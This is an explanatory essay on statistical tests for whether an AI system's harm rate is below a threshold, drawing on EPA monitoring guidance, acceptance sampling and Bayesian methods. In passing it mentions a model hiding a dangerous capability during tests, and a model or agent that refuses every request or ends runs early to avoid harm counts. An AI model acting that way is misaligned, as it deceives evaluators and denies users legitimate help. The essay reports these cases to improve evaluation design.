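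Even tests for excess produce many false alarms if an agency runs enough of them. In its 2009 guidance on monitoring groundwater at waste facilities, EPA considers tests that each have a 1% chance of a false alarm. A clean facility has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm with 20 tests, and more than 63% with 100. Checking five chemicals in ten wells twice a year already takes 100 tests. EPA therefore recommends designing the whole programme so that a clean facility has a 10% chance of any false alarm in a year. For a facility that runs 1,600 tests a year, each test can then have a false-alarm rate of only about 1 in 16,000.

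If 100 tests for excess already cause this much trouble, it would be unworkable to require new proof twice a year that every well is clean. But the argument assumes that most systems are acceptable. If the proportions were reversed, with 950 systems at 2% and 50 at 0.5%, the test for excess would miss about 146 bad systems. Regulators with years of monitoring data may know whether most systems are acceptable, but nobody knows this for a new kind of system, so the argument suits routine monitoring much better than a first release.

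### When no sample can prove compliance

Sometimes no test can prove that a rate is acceptable. If the threshold is zero, the test for clearance has the null hypothesis "the rate is at or above 0", which covers every possible rate, so no data could reject it. Even a million harmless trials are compatible with a true rate of one in ten million.

For most radioactive sites, EPA and its partner agencies use Scenario A, which presumes that the site exceeds the limit. But some release criteria allow no added radioactivity, and for these EPA recommends the opposite presumption, Scenario B, in Revision 2 of MARSSIM (July 2026).

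This would be far too lenient if any survey were accepted, so the planning team also has to choose a discrimination limit, a higher level that the survey must be able to distinguish reliably from the release limit. EPA calls the range between the two limits the gray region and treats mistakes about sites in that range as relatively minor.

EPA works through an example with a release limit of zero and a discrimination limit of 100 becquerels of radioactivity per kilogram of soil. The measurements have a standard deviation of 50. At a clean site, measurement error scatters the readings around zero, so each reading has a 50% chance of being positive. The surveyors count the positive readings and apply the same binomial test for excess as in the running example, with 50% in place of 1%. By EPA's formula, keeping both errors at 5% takes 12 measurements. EPA adds 20% to allow for lost data, which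 rounds up to 15. The site fails if 12 or more of the 15 readings are positive. A site at the discrimination limit fails 99.97% of the time.

A survey still needs a discrimination limit when the null hypothesis is reversed. The EPA Science Advisory Board's *Review of Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual, Revision 2* (2022) explains that the required sample size grows without limit as the gray region shrinks, whichever hypothesis is the null. The survey is feasible only because the team accepts that it may miss contamination below the discrimination limit.

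The same method works for harm counts. If the threshold is zero, a single harm shows that the rate exceeds it. An evaluator who chooses a discrimination limit of 0.1% needs 2,995 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harm if the true rate equals that limit.

This argument is correct, but it applies only to thresholds at or very near zero. With a threshold of 1%, a developer can prove compliance by running enough trials on a good enough system. The EPA Science Advisory Board supported Scenario B only for cases where Scenario A is infeasible, so its support is not a precedent for presuming ordinary systems acceptable.

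### How many trials it takes to show excess

Anyone who uses the test for excess needs to know how likely it is to catch a bad system. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose an alternative rate, p1, above p0, and the power that the test must have at that rate. For example, the evaluator may want an 80% chance of catching a system with a harm rate of 2%.
2. For a given n, find the critical count c, the cut-off for showing excess at the 5% level.
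3. Compute P(k ≥ c) when the rate is p1. If it is below the required power, increase n and repeat.

In the running example, this gives the cut-off of 16 harms and the power of 85% at a true rate of 2%.

A normal approximation gives n directly. The count has a mean of np and a variance of np(1 − p), so the critical count is roughly np0 + zα√(np0(1 − p0)), where zα is 1.645 for a 5% level. For the test to have the required power, the critical count must lie at or below np1 − zβ√(np1(1 − p1)), where zβ is 0.842 for 80% power. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

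n = [(zα√(p0(1 − p0)) + zβ√(p1(1 − p1))) / (p1 − p0)]²

The gap between the two rates affects the required number of trials most, because the formula divides by the square of that gap. With p0 at 1%, the formula gives 793 trials to detect a rate of 2% and 2,830 to detect 1.5%.

Both figures are too low. With 793 trials, the critical count is 14 and the exact power at a true rate of 2% is only 72%. The exact power first reaches 80% at 905 trials, but it drops whenever the critical count rises, so it stays above 80% only from 1,015 trials onwards. For a true rate of 1.5%, the exact calculation gives about 3,010 trials.

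The approximation also overstates the power in the running example when the true rate is 1.5%, giving 48% where the exact figure is 43%. For a true rate of 2%, it gives 86%, which is close. The error is worse in small samples. EPA's table for the soil survey uses a normal approximation and reports a 36% chance of detecting contamination of 25 becquerels per kilogram, but adding up the binomial terms gives 27%. The formula is a good starting point for choosing n, but evaluators should check the answer with exact sums before settling on a sample size.

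### Why it can pay to test very little

The main objection to this default is that it rewards developers for testing too little to detect excess harm. With 100 trials and a threshold of 1%, it takes at least four harms to show that the rate is too high, because three or more would occur 7.9% of the time at a true rate of exactly 1%. A system with a true rate of 2% would pass this test 86% of the time. It would pass a test with 1,000 trials only 15% of the time, but that test would cost the developer ten times as much.

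| Trials | Harms that show excess | Chance of flagging a 2% system | True rate that the test flags 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6% | 14% |
| 100 | 4 | 14% | 5.4% |
| 300 | 7 | 39% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 16 | 85% | 1.9% |
| 3,000 | 40 | over 99% | 1.5% |

A cynical developer could make a pass even more likely by running six trials. The test then requires two harms to show excess, so even a system with a harm rate of 10% will pass 89% of the time. All of these tests are still valid at the 5% level.

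Mapstone made this objection about environmental monitoring. If the false-alarm rate is fixed at 5%, a developer who doesn't care about the environment does best with monitoring that is cheap and insensitive. Mapstone had reviewed many unpublished monitoring reports, and many concluded that there was no impact. Very few of those had less than a 40% chance of missing an impact, even one that changed the measured quantity by 80% to 100%. This is one reviewer's impression, without a published count. It also doesn't show that developers chose weak studies deliberately, since tight budgets would produce them too, but the incentive exists whether or not anyone consciously acts on it.

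The incentive also depends on readers mistaking a non-significant result for evidence of safety, which the European Environment Agency warns can happen with studies of environmental hazards. If regulators and the public treated passing a six-trial test as worthless, nobody would gain from running one.

EPA tells regulators to watch the design and execution of Scenario B surveys carefully. Under that scenario, a contaminated site can be released merely because the survey took too few samples. The operator has good reason to do the survey well under Scenario A, where a weak one may fail a clean site.

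### Fixing the detectable rate beforehand

Defenders of the test for excess have a good reply. The evaluator can fix p1 and the required power before testing begins, and reject any test that falls short. The report should also give the detectable rate, meaning the true rate that the test would flag with the required power. "We found no significant excess" sounds reassuring after 100 trials. "We found no significant excess, and would have had an 80% chance of finding one if the true rate were 5.4%" sounds much less so when the limit is 1%. (An adaptive audit, which decides as it goes along how many trials to run, needs different calculations.)

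EPA already recommends minimum power for groundwater tests. Each test should have at least a 55% to 60% chance per year of detecting a rise of three standard deviations above the normal level, and 80% to 85% for a rise of four. Under Scenario B, EPA also requires surveyors to recalculate the power after the survey, using the number of usable measurements and the variability they found. The recalculation is simpler for harm counts, because the power depends only on n, p0, p1 and the significance level. An evaluator who planned 1,000 trials and had to discard 200 repeats the calculation with 800.

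The recalculation must use the p1 that the evaluator chose beforehand. After 12 harms in 1,000 trials, for example, the power at the observed rate of 1.2% is about 15%. That number depends only on the count and the design, so it gives no information beyond the p-value.

Mapstone's solution was to make weak testing risky for the developer. The parties first agree on the smallest effect that matters, without considering the cost of monitoring. They then let the false-alarm rate vary with the miss rate instead of fixing it at 5%. If they consider the two errors equally bad, they set the cut-off where the two rates are closest to equal. With 100 trials and a p1 of 2%, the cut-off is two harms, and a system exactly at the threshold will fail 26% of the time. With 1,000 trials, the cut-off is 15 harms, and the same system will fail 8% of the time. A developer with an acceptable system now has a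 reason to pay for the larger test, but one who knows the system is bad still does not.

Neither solution tells the evaluator what p1 should be. EPA had this problem with its groundwater rules. It could not require a minimum power in the regulations because that meant specifying the smallest increase that mattered for each chemical, and it did not know enough about the effects on health and the environment. For some kinds of test, it instead set a minimum false-alarm rate of 1%, so that facilities could not make their tests too insensitive by requiring overwhelming evidence of an increase. A developer who cannot choose a small n may still argue for a large p1, and statistics cannot determine whether that value is acceptable.

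Systems with harm rates between p0 and p1 remain a problem, because a test with 85% power at 2% still passes a system with a rate of 1.5% more than half the time. Calling this range a gray region is fair only if harm rates in it are tolerable, and if they are, the threshold may be too low.

Making this reply also means conceding a good deal to the other side. If the evaluator demands 95% power at 2%, a system with a true rate of 2% has at most a 5% chance of passing, so any system that passes has also passed a test for clearance at a threshold of 2%. The EPA Science Advisory Board observed about the two scenarios that the two types of error switch places if the gap between the rates stays the same.

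So a developer whose test is too small can no longer rely on the presumption. If 100 trials show no significant excess, the evaluator asks for more trials instead of passing the system. The EPA Science Advisory Board told EPA to retract the idea that Scenario B moves the burden of proof to the regulator. In the Board's view, the burden stays on whoever uses the manual to get a site released, who must show that the survey was powerful enough to detect a contaminated site.

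## The case for presuming the rate unacceptable until shown otherwise

A developer who has to prove that a test for excess harm was powerful enough already carries much of the burden of proof. It may be simpler to make the developer prove that the harm rate is below the threshold. Under that rule, the system with 9 harms in 1,000 trials would not be released, because a system exactly at the 1% threshold would show 9 or fewer harms about 46% of the time.

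### Capping the worse error

The significance level caps the probability of only one of the two errors, so if one is clearly worse, it makes sense to cap that one. This has long been a convention among statisticians, and EPA quotes textbooks from 1974 and 1977 that describe it.

EPA's planning guidance makes the convention a rule for problems of regulatory compliance, human health and ecological risk. The planning team decides which wrong decision would have worse consequences near the limit, then takes as its null hypothesis the situation in which that error can happen. At a former nuclear site, the worse error is to release land that is still contaminated, so MARSSIM normally presumes that a site exceeds the limit (Scenario A), an approach EPA describes as "guilty until proven innocent".

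The rule helps only people who already agree on which error is worse. For advanced AI, supporters of this default think releasing a very dangerous system is obviously worse, because it could do permanent damage to the whole world, while withholding a safe one delays its benefits by some years. This argument is persuasive for catastrophic harms, but much less so for minor ones, such as a chatbot being rude in 1% of conversations.

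### Who has the information and the budget

A developer can improve a bad system's chances of passing the test for excess by running only six trials. No system can pass the test for clearance at a 1% threshold with fewer than 299 trials, so a developer with a good system has a reason to pay for a large test.

The developer also usually knows more about the system than anyone else. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that international law obliges states to regulate AI, takes this point from Judge Weeramantry's 1995 dissent at the International Court of Justice in a dispute over French nuclear tests. He reasoned that the burden of proof should fall on the party causing a threat of irreversible damage, because that party may hold most of the information about it. Similarly, AI developers know how they trained the model, and they can run far more trials on it than an outside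 auditor with limited access.

Under the test for excess, a system that nobody has tested counts as acceptable. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe that AI evaluations readily produce evidence that a model can do something dangerous, but rarely produce rigorous evidence that it cannot do so at the rates that matter for policy. If a team fails to find a dangerous behaviour, the model may lack it, the team may have looked badly, or the model might have hidden it during tests. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Earlier flights had shown unexpected damage without ending in disaster, but Feynman thought this did not guarantee that the next flight would be safe unless engineers completely understood the problem.

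Wasil and colleagues want AI developers to make a positive case that their activities keep risks below limits set by regulators. Their model is nuclear power, where a reactor design must be shown to have an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. *Taking control* (2023) goes further and would prohibit AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer has such evidence. It objects to company policies that rely on tests for dangerous capabilities, because those policies let developers continue until a danger has already appeared.

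*Taking control* also concedes that AI experts do not know how to show this kind of safety. Critics can fairly reply that a demand nobody can meet is a ban, and some supporters would probably accept a ban. But this criticism is much weaker against a limit on a harm rate. If evaluators can agree on what counts as a harm and sample trials fairly, a developer with a safe enough system knows exactly how to show that it meets the limit.

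### Fixing the limit before the test

A developer who may choose the threshold after seeing the results can nearly always pass. For example, if nine harms in 1,000 trials give an upper bound of 1.57% on the harm rate, the developer can claim that the acceptable rate had always been 2%.

Levy and Perl propose a certificate that requires the public authority to set the acceptable failure probability, and the range of inputs it covers, before the developer computes the upper bound. They compare this choice to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility. Engineering cannot determine how many accidents are acceptable, so they want the choice made through public deliberation, with the reasons recorded. Once the authority has published the acceptable probability and the confidence level, anyone can calculate how many trials the developer will need.

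Presuming the rate unacceptable until shown otherwise is very different from letting companies govern themselves. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) criticizes existing safety frameworks for letting the developer select the risk categories, set the thresholds and judge whether its own precautions are good enough. Requiring proof from a developer achieves little if the developer also decides what counts as proof.

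Even when an outside body sets the limit, the developer still controls the evidence. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that developers demonstrate safety, but adds that governments must build the capacity to check their claims. Paying a private auditor does not fully solve the problem, because a developer that picks its own auditor creates a conflict of interest, as AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out. The article proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that insurers lose their own money if they judge the risk badly. In a harm-rate test, an auditor is most needed for drawing the trials and scoring the outcomes, since the arithmetic afterwards is easy to check.

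### The zero-harm plan and the rule of three

The simplest way to earn clearance is to run n trials and pass only if none of them ends in harm. A system exactly at the threshold gets through one trial without harm with probability 1 − p0, and through all n with probability (1 − p0)^n. Any worse system has a smaller chance. To keep the chance of a false clearance at or below α, the evaluator needs:

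(1 − p0)^n ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p0) ≤ ln(α). Since ln(1 − p0) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p0)

With α at 5% and p0 at 1%, the right-hand side is −2.996 / −0.01005, or 298.07, so the developer needs 299 harmless trials.

When p0 is small, ln(1 − p0) is very close to −p0, so n is about 3/p0. Equivalently, n trials without harm give a 95% upper bound on the harm rate of about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made this "rule of three" well known among doctors in 1983, though according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the medical literature had discussed it since 1975.

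In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule of three whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has lost no patients in 50 operations has shown only that the death rate is below about 6%. Eypasch and colleagues recommended the rule for more than 30 cases. With 30 cases it gives an upper bound of 10%, where the exact bound is 9.5%, and with 10 cases it gives 30%, where the exact bound is 26%, so the rule errs on the cautious side.

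The 3 is for a one-sided 95% bound. For 90% confidence it becomes 2.3, and for 99% it becomes 4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that allows other confidence levels, since 95% may not suit a small early study. Software that reports a two-sided 95% interval uses 3.7, which is usually why two correct calculations disagree.

Kaur applies the exact version to AI safety benchmarks. A model with no harmful outputs on 520 prompts has a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on its harm rate, and one with none on 2,100 prompts has a bound of 0.14%. Both bounds fall below a 1% threshold, but only the second falls below 0.5%. Very low thresholds are impractical to test this way. Showing that a program fails less than once in a billion runs would take about three billion runs without a failure, according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026).

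This upper bound is easily mistaken for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that never appeared in trials and were found only after a drug went on sale. This can make a side effect look more common than it is. If nobody in a trial of 300 patients had the side effect, the rule gives 1%, even if the true figure is one in a million.

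### Allowing a few harms

The zero-harm plan needs the fewest trials, but a good system fails if it causes a single harm by chance. A developer can reduce this risk by running a larger test that allows one or more harms. For an allowance of c harms, the evaluator finds the smallest number of trials, n, at which a system exactly at the threshold would show c or fewer harms at most 5% of the time. There is no simple formula for n when c is above zero, so a computer tries increasing values until one meets this condition.

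| Harms allowed | Trials needed | Chance of clearing a 0.5% system | Chance of clearing a 0.2% system | Chance of clearing a 0.1% system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 76% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 87% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 93% | 99% |
| 4 | 913 | 52% | 96% | over 99% |

All five plans limit false clearance to 5% at a harm rate of 1%, so the regulator has no strong reason to object to any of them. The choice matters a lot to the developer, because a system with a harm rate of 0.1% fails the zero-harm plan about a quarter of the time. Allowing one harm and running 174 more trials reduces that to 8%.

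The 1,000 trials of the running example allow 4 harms, the same number as 913 trials. The 87 extra trials give a system with a 0.5% harm rate more chances to fail, so it passes only 44% of the time. They also lower the chance of a false clearance at the threshold from 5.0% to 2.9%, which is stricter than the test requires. The developer would do better with 1,049 trials, which allow 5 harms and raise the chance of passing to 57%.

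Before testing starts, the developer must choose how many harms a passing system may show. Suppose the plan was to require no harms in 299 trials, and one harm occurs, a rate of 0.3%. A system exactly at the threshold shows 0 or 1 harms in 299 trials about 20% of the time, so an evaluator who would have accepted either result was running a test with about a 20% chance of false clearance.

A developer who fails the zero-harm plan could instead switch to the plan that allows one harm and continue to 473 trials. This looks more respectable, but the one-harm plan is valid only if it was chosen at the start. Switching to it after a failure gives the system two chances to pass, so the overall chance of clearing a system with a 1% harm rate is 7.6%. If the developer is willing to keep switching until the plan allows three harms, the chance reaches 10.7%. An evaluator can build a second chance into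 the design, but each chance then needs a stricter cut-off. For example, the evaluator can allow two separate attempts at the zero-harm plan at 2.5% each, with 368 trials per attempt.

Levy and Perl's proposal leaves open how to handle repeated attempts at certification. A developer whose system fails can retrain it on the inputs that caused trouble and apply again. A regulator should want this if retraining lowers the harm rate. But if retraining changes nothing, a system at the threshold has a 5% chance of passing each time, and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A regulator who allows unlimited attempts should therefore record the failures and make the test stricter for later attempts.

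### What clearance costs an acceptable system

This default withholds some acceptable systems. A system with a harm rate of 0.5%, half the threshold, fails the 299-trial plan 78% of the time and the 1,000-trial test 56% of the time. The EPA acknowledges the same problem in Scenario A, where many sites slightly below the limit may fail unless surveyors take many measurements. Levy and Perl admit that their conservative bound may force developers to retrain or abandon systems that are safe enough.

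Defenders reply that a developer can buy the release with a larger sample. The next table gives the smallest plan that clears a system at least 80% of the time, with a threshold of 1% and a level of 5%:

| True harm rate | Trials needed | Harms allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 473 | 1 |
| 0.2% | 628 | 2 |
| 0.5% | 1,941 | 12 |
| 0.8% | about 14,000 | about 120 |
| 0.9% | about 58,500 | about 545 |

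Moving from 0.8% to 0.9% halves the distance to the threshold and roughly quadruples the number of trials, because the normal approximation from the test for excess divides by the square of the gap between the two rates. The same approximation works for clearance if p1 is the lower rate. For a system at 0.5%, it gives 1,990 trials, close to the exact 1,941.

*agent-risk* (2026), a paper on assessing changes to AI agents, proves that the number of runs any valid procedure needs grows without limit as the safety margin shrinks to zero. The same random numbers can determine the outcomes of two systems, one just below the threshold and one just above it. If their rates are close enough, the two systems will almost always produce identical records, so an evaluator who rarely clears the second must also rarely clear the first. At the threshold, the chance of clearance is at most 5%, however many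 trials the developer runs.

How much this matters depends on the effort each trial takes. If software can run and score the trials, 58,500 of them may take very little effort. If an expert needs ten minutes to judge each outcome, 299 trials take about 50 hours, 1,941 take about 320 hours, and 58,500 take nearly five years of full-time work.

The developer can also spend money on improving the system instead of on more testing. EPA tells site owners to weigh extra sampling against extra clean-up, and developers can make the same trade-off with harm rates. Reducing a system's rate from 0.5% to 0.1% raises its chance of passing the 299-trial plan from 22% to 74%. This incentive to go well below the limit is one of the best features of the test for clearance. The test for excess provides little such incentive, since a system exactly at the limit already passes at least 95% of the time.

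Relaxing the significance level from 5% to 10% also cuts the zero-harm plan from 299 trials to 230, and a system at 2% still passes only 1% of the time. Radiation protection treats health risk as proportional to dose, so a site 10% over the limit carries only 10% more risk than one at the limit. EPA therefore thinks planners might accept a fairly high chance of releasing such a site, as long as the chance is much smaller for worse sites. The same reasoning applies to many harm rates, because a system at 1.1% causes 10% more harms than one at 1%. But if the damage jumps once the rate passes some point, the same reasoning supports a strict level.

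### When more trials do not buy the release

The reply that developers can run more trials works well when trials are cheap and the system's harm rate is far below the threshold. It is much weaker in several other situations.

A system whose true harm rate is only slightly below the threshold is likely to fail the test. A regulator who sets a limit of 1% and expects developers to run 1,000 trials in effect requires a rate of about 0.3%, because only systems at or below that rate pass at least 80% of the time. With the 299-trial plan, the figure is about 0.07%. This is fine if the regulator chose 1% with that margin in mind. But if a rate of 0.9% is acceptable, the regulator is blocking systems that meet the stated standard, and should either raise the threshold or acknowledge that the real one is lower.

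Sometimes nobody can supply enough trials to show that the rate is acceptable. In other cases, a small company may be unable to pay for thousands of expert judgements that a large one can easily afford, so presuming the rate unacceptable can protect large developers from competition. More trials also don't help if they repeat the same few situations or if the scoring misses the harm.

A developer may also win approval for release by making the system useless. A language model that refuses every request will pass almost any test for harmful answers. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *CORE-RL*, which presents a scheme for testing control software whose inner workings the buyer cannot see. They noticed that a software agent can avoid every safety violation by ending each run immediately, so they count a run as a failure if the agent breaks a safety limit or does not complete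 its task. They approve the agent only if the exact upper bound on the failure rate is within the buyer's limit. This closes the loophole, but the bound then covers unfinished tasks as well as harm.

The reply is weakest when waiting itself causes harm. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, study a case where waiting does little harm. Their method sends some inputs to a simple model instead of an accurate one that needs more computation, but only if an exact upper bound shows that the simple model rarely does much worse. Otherwise, every input goes to the accurate model, so the presumption against the simple model only adds computing time.

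Suppose the fallback is a hospital procedure that harms 3% of patients, and the new system's true rate is 0.9%. While the developer collects 58,500 trials to show that the new system's rate is below 1%, the old procedure harms 30 patients in every 1,000 instead of 9. Withholding the new system is then the worse error, so EPA's rule would make "the rate is acceptable" the null hypothesis.

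## The case for pricing both errors instead of choosing a default

EPA's rule makes a planning team decide which error is worse, but not how much worse. A team that considers a false clearance twice as bad as a false alarm presumes the rate unacceptable and tests at the usual 5% level, and it may well do the same if it considers a false clearance ten thousand times as bad. People who dislike both defaults think that whoever decides on a release should estimate how many times worse one error is than the other.

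### Limiting both errors

Manufacturers already limit both errors when they use acceptance sampling. A buyer inspects n items from a large batch and accepts the batch if at most c of them are defective. Beforehand, the buyer and the seller agree on an acceptable defect rate and an intolerable one. The producer's risk is the chance that the buyer rejects a batch with the acceptable rate, and the consumer's risk is the chance that the buyer accepts a batch with the intolerable rate. In a harm-rate test, these are the risks of a false alarm and a false clearance.

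The theory is the same as for a test for excess with a planned power. The textbook chapter *Variables Sampling Plans* explains that the producer's risk is the test's significance level, and one minus the consumer's risk is its power at the intolerable rate. But here the two parties have to negotiate both risks, so neither is just a by-product of the sample size.

NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives two equations for n and c:

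P(k ≤ c at the acceptable rate) = 1 − producer's risk

P(k ≤ c at the intolerable rate) = consumer's risk

In practice, the evaluator looks for the smallest plan that keeps both risks within their limits. Suppose the acceptable rate is 0.5%, the intolerable rate is 2%, and the limits are 5% for the producer and 10% for the consumer. The search goes like this:

1. Start with an allowance of c = 0 harms.
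2. Find the smallest n at which a system with a 2% harm rate passes at most 10% of the time.
3. Check whether a system with a 0.5% rate passes at least 95% of the time. If it doesn't, raise c by one and go back to step 2.

| Harms allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a 0.5% system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 114 | 56% |
| 1 | 194 | 75% |
| 2 | 265 | 85% |
| 3 | 333 | 91% |
| 4 | 398 | 94.9% |
| 5 | 462 | 97.0% |

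A limit of four harms narrowly misses the risk targets, so the plan allows up to five harms in 462 trials. Its producer's risk is 3.0% and its consumer's risk is just under 10%. If the parties can run 523 trials, keeping the limit at five harms brings both risks to just under 5%.

The operating characteristic curve shows how often a plan accepts at every possible true rate. For 462 trials and five harms, it passes through these points:

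| True harm rate | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | 97% | 68% | 31% | 10% | 0.6% |

Supporters of either default would object to the 68%, because with a 1% threshold the test for excess would give at least 95% and the test for clearance at most 5%. This plan sets no limit on the chance of error for harm rates between 0.5% and 2%, so people would argue about where to put those two rates instead of which null hypothesis to choose. That is probably an improvement, since people can discuss whether a 2% harm rate is intolerable without knowing statistics.

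In a factory, the cost of a false alarm is also fairly easy to work out, because the buyer can inspect every item in a rejected batch and replace the defective ones. In a NIST example, the buyer samples 52 items from each batch of 10,000 and accepts the batch if no more than three are defective. If 3% of items are defective, the buyer rejects 7% of batches and inspects an average of 753 items per batch. Developers can't usually inspect all of a system's future outcomes and replace the harmful ones, so the loss from withholding a system is harder to work out.

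### Expected loss and the prior

The limits of 5% and 10% are still conventions. To derive a cut-off from costs, let L be the cost of a false clearance divided by the cost of a false alarm. If we measure losses in false alarms, releasing the system has an expected loss of L times the probability that its rate is above p0. Withholding it has an expected loss equal to the probability that its rate is at or below p0. Releasing is therefore better when:

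P(p > p0, given the data) < 1 / (1 + L)

If a false clearance is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the evaluator should release the system when the probability that the harm rate exceeds the threshold is below 5%. If it is 100 times as bad, that probability must be below about 1%.

Calculating this probability, which is not the p-value, requires a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each harm rate was before the test. A beta distribution is convenient because updating it takes only addition. If the prior is Beta(a, b), the updated distribution, or posterior, after k harms in n trials is Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

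Take the smallest zero-harm plan for a 1% threshold, in which 299 trials produce no harms. The table compares the uniform prior, the Jeffreys prior, and a prior for an evaluator who has seen similar systems with rates around 2%:

| Prior | Chance that p > 1% before the test | Chance that p > 1% after it | Release if L is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 99% | 4.9% | 19 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 94% | 1.4% | about 70 |
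| Similar systems, Beta(2, 98) | 74% | 9.2% | 9.9 |

All three evaluators saw the same clean record, but the highest cost ratio at which they would release the system varies by a factor of seven. The evaluator with the third prior was the least suspicious before the test but the most suspicious after it. Under the uniform prior, most of the probability of a harm rate above the threshold lies at very high rates, which 299 harmless trials rule out. Under the third prior, that probability is concentrated near 2%, and a clean record is much weaker evidence against a rate that low.

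The prior matters less once some harms have occurred. For 9 harms in 1,000 trials, the probability that the rate is above 1% is 46%, 39% and 46% under the three priors. All three evaluators would release the system if the two errors were equally bad and withhold it if a false clearance were twice as bad. This settles the case on which the two defaults disagreed, provided someone is willing to specify L.

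This calculation treats a harm rate of 1.1% as just as bad as a rate of 20%. A more realistic loss function might assign a fixed loss to each harm and a fixed benefit to each use. The decision then needs no null hypothesis and depends only on the posterior mean. The evaluator releases the system if that mean is below the break-even rate. With a uniform prior, 9 harms in 1,000 trials give a posterior mean of 10/1,002, or 0.998%, so the system barely passes if the break-even rate is 1%.

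### The worst prior that fits a limited belief

Each of these priors assigns a probability to every range of harm rates, and few experts could defend that much detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the expert states only one or two beliefs, and the evaluator searches all the priors consistent with those beliefs for the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) develops a version for safety software. One example is the computerised protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for each demand on the system, and regulators eventually accepted a claim of 1 in 1,000.

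Suppose an expert is 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.05%, and specifies nothing else about it. Before any testing, the worst prior consistent with that statement puts 99% probability on a rate of exactly 0.05% and the remaining 1% on certain failure. The expected failure rate is then about 1.05%, which is 21 times the expert's bound, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% of doubt. Testing lowers the worst expected rate quickly, because a system that always fails can't pass a single test. The rate falls to 0.057% after 50 failure-free demands and to 0.0504% after 1,000.

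The worst expected rate never falls below 0.05%, however long the clean record, because the expert said nothing about how plausible the lower rates are. Bishop and colleagues show that the expert can get below this limit by giving some probability to the software having no faults. If that probability is 50%, the worst expected rate after 1,000 clean demands is 0.019%. That belief is reasonable for a very simple program with a formal proof of correctness, but it is hard to imagine anyone defending it for a large language model.

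An expected rate suits a loss that charges for each harm. For a threshold, the evaluator needs the worst probability that the rate is too high, which Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out for self-driving cars. Suppose the expert has confidence θ that the rate is at most ε, which is somewhere below p0. After n clean trials, the worst prior has put all of that confidence at ε and all of the doubt just above p0, where it is hardest for testing to remove. The result is:

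Worst P(p > p0) = (1 − θ)(1 − p0)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p0)^n]

Suppose 299 trials produce no harm and the threshold is 1%. If an expert was 90% confident before the trials that the rate was at most 0.1%, the probability that the rate exceeds the threshold is at most 0.7%. With 50% confidence, this upper limit is 6.3%, and with 10% confidence it is 38%.

The method is sometimes less strict than an ordinary test. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes fatal accidents no more often than human drivers do, the standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues' method requires 69 million if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if that confidence is only 10%. Once deaths occur, the method can require far more miles than the standard calculation. In an example with 43 deaths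 and a slightly stricter target, it requires 79 billion miles even with 90% prior confidence, compared with 5 billion for the standard calculation.

A prior that is the worst case for one claim is generally not the worst case for another. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing one leads to unjustified optimism. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive the worst-case prior for a further claim, that the software will get through its next m demands without failing, and again find a different one. Reporting that an assessment "used a conservative prior" therefore means little without stating which claim the prior is conservative for. Salako and Muhammad add that as the assessor specifies more beliefs, the worst-case answer converges to the answer from an ordinary complete prior.

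Conservative Bayesian inference is the best available reply to the complaint that a prior can include any assumption its author likes. The assessor has to defend only one or two numbers, and the method fills in the rest of the prior with the assumptions least favorable to the system. But the result still depends heavily on those numbers, as the drop from 38% to 0.7% shows.

### How far a clean result must shift the odds

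Kaur gives a simpler rule for AI evaluations that compares only two harm rates, one acceptable and one not. Before the test, the evaluator states the prior odds, meaning the probability of the unacceptable rate divided by the probability of the acceptable one. Each harmless trial multiplies these odds by a number slightly below 1. The expected losses balance when the final odds equal 1/L, so a clean result justifies release if it multiplies the odds by no more than:

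1 / (L × prior odds)

Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds that the harm rate is an unacceptable 1% rather than an acceptable 0.5%. Release is then justified only if the odds of the unacceptable rate fall to 1 to 100 or lower. Each harmless trial multiplies those odds by 0.99/0.995, so this takes 915 trials without harm.

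The 299-trial plan looks weak by this standard. Passing it shifts the odds toward a harm rate of 0.5% rather than 1% by a factor of only 4.5, so with even prior odds it justifies release only if a false clearance is at most 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm. A regulator who demanded "95% confidence" with catastrophic harms in mind would probably be surprised by this.

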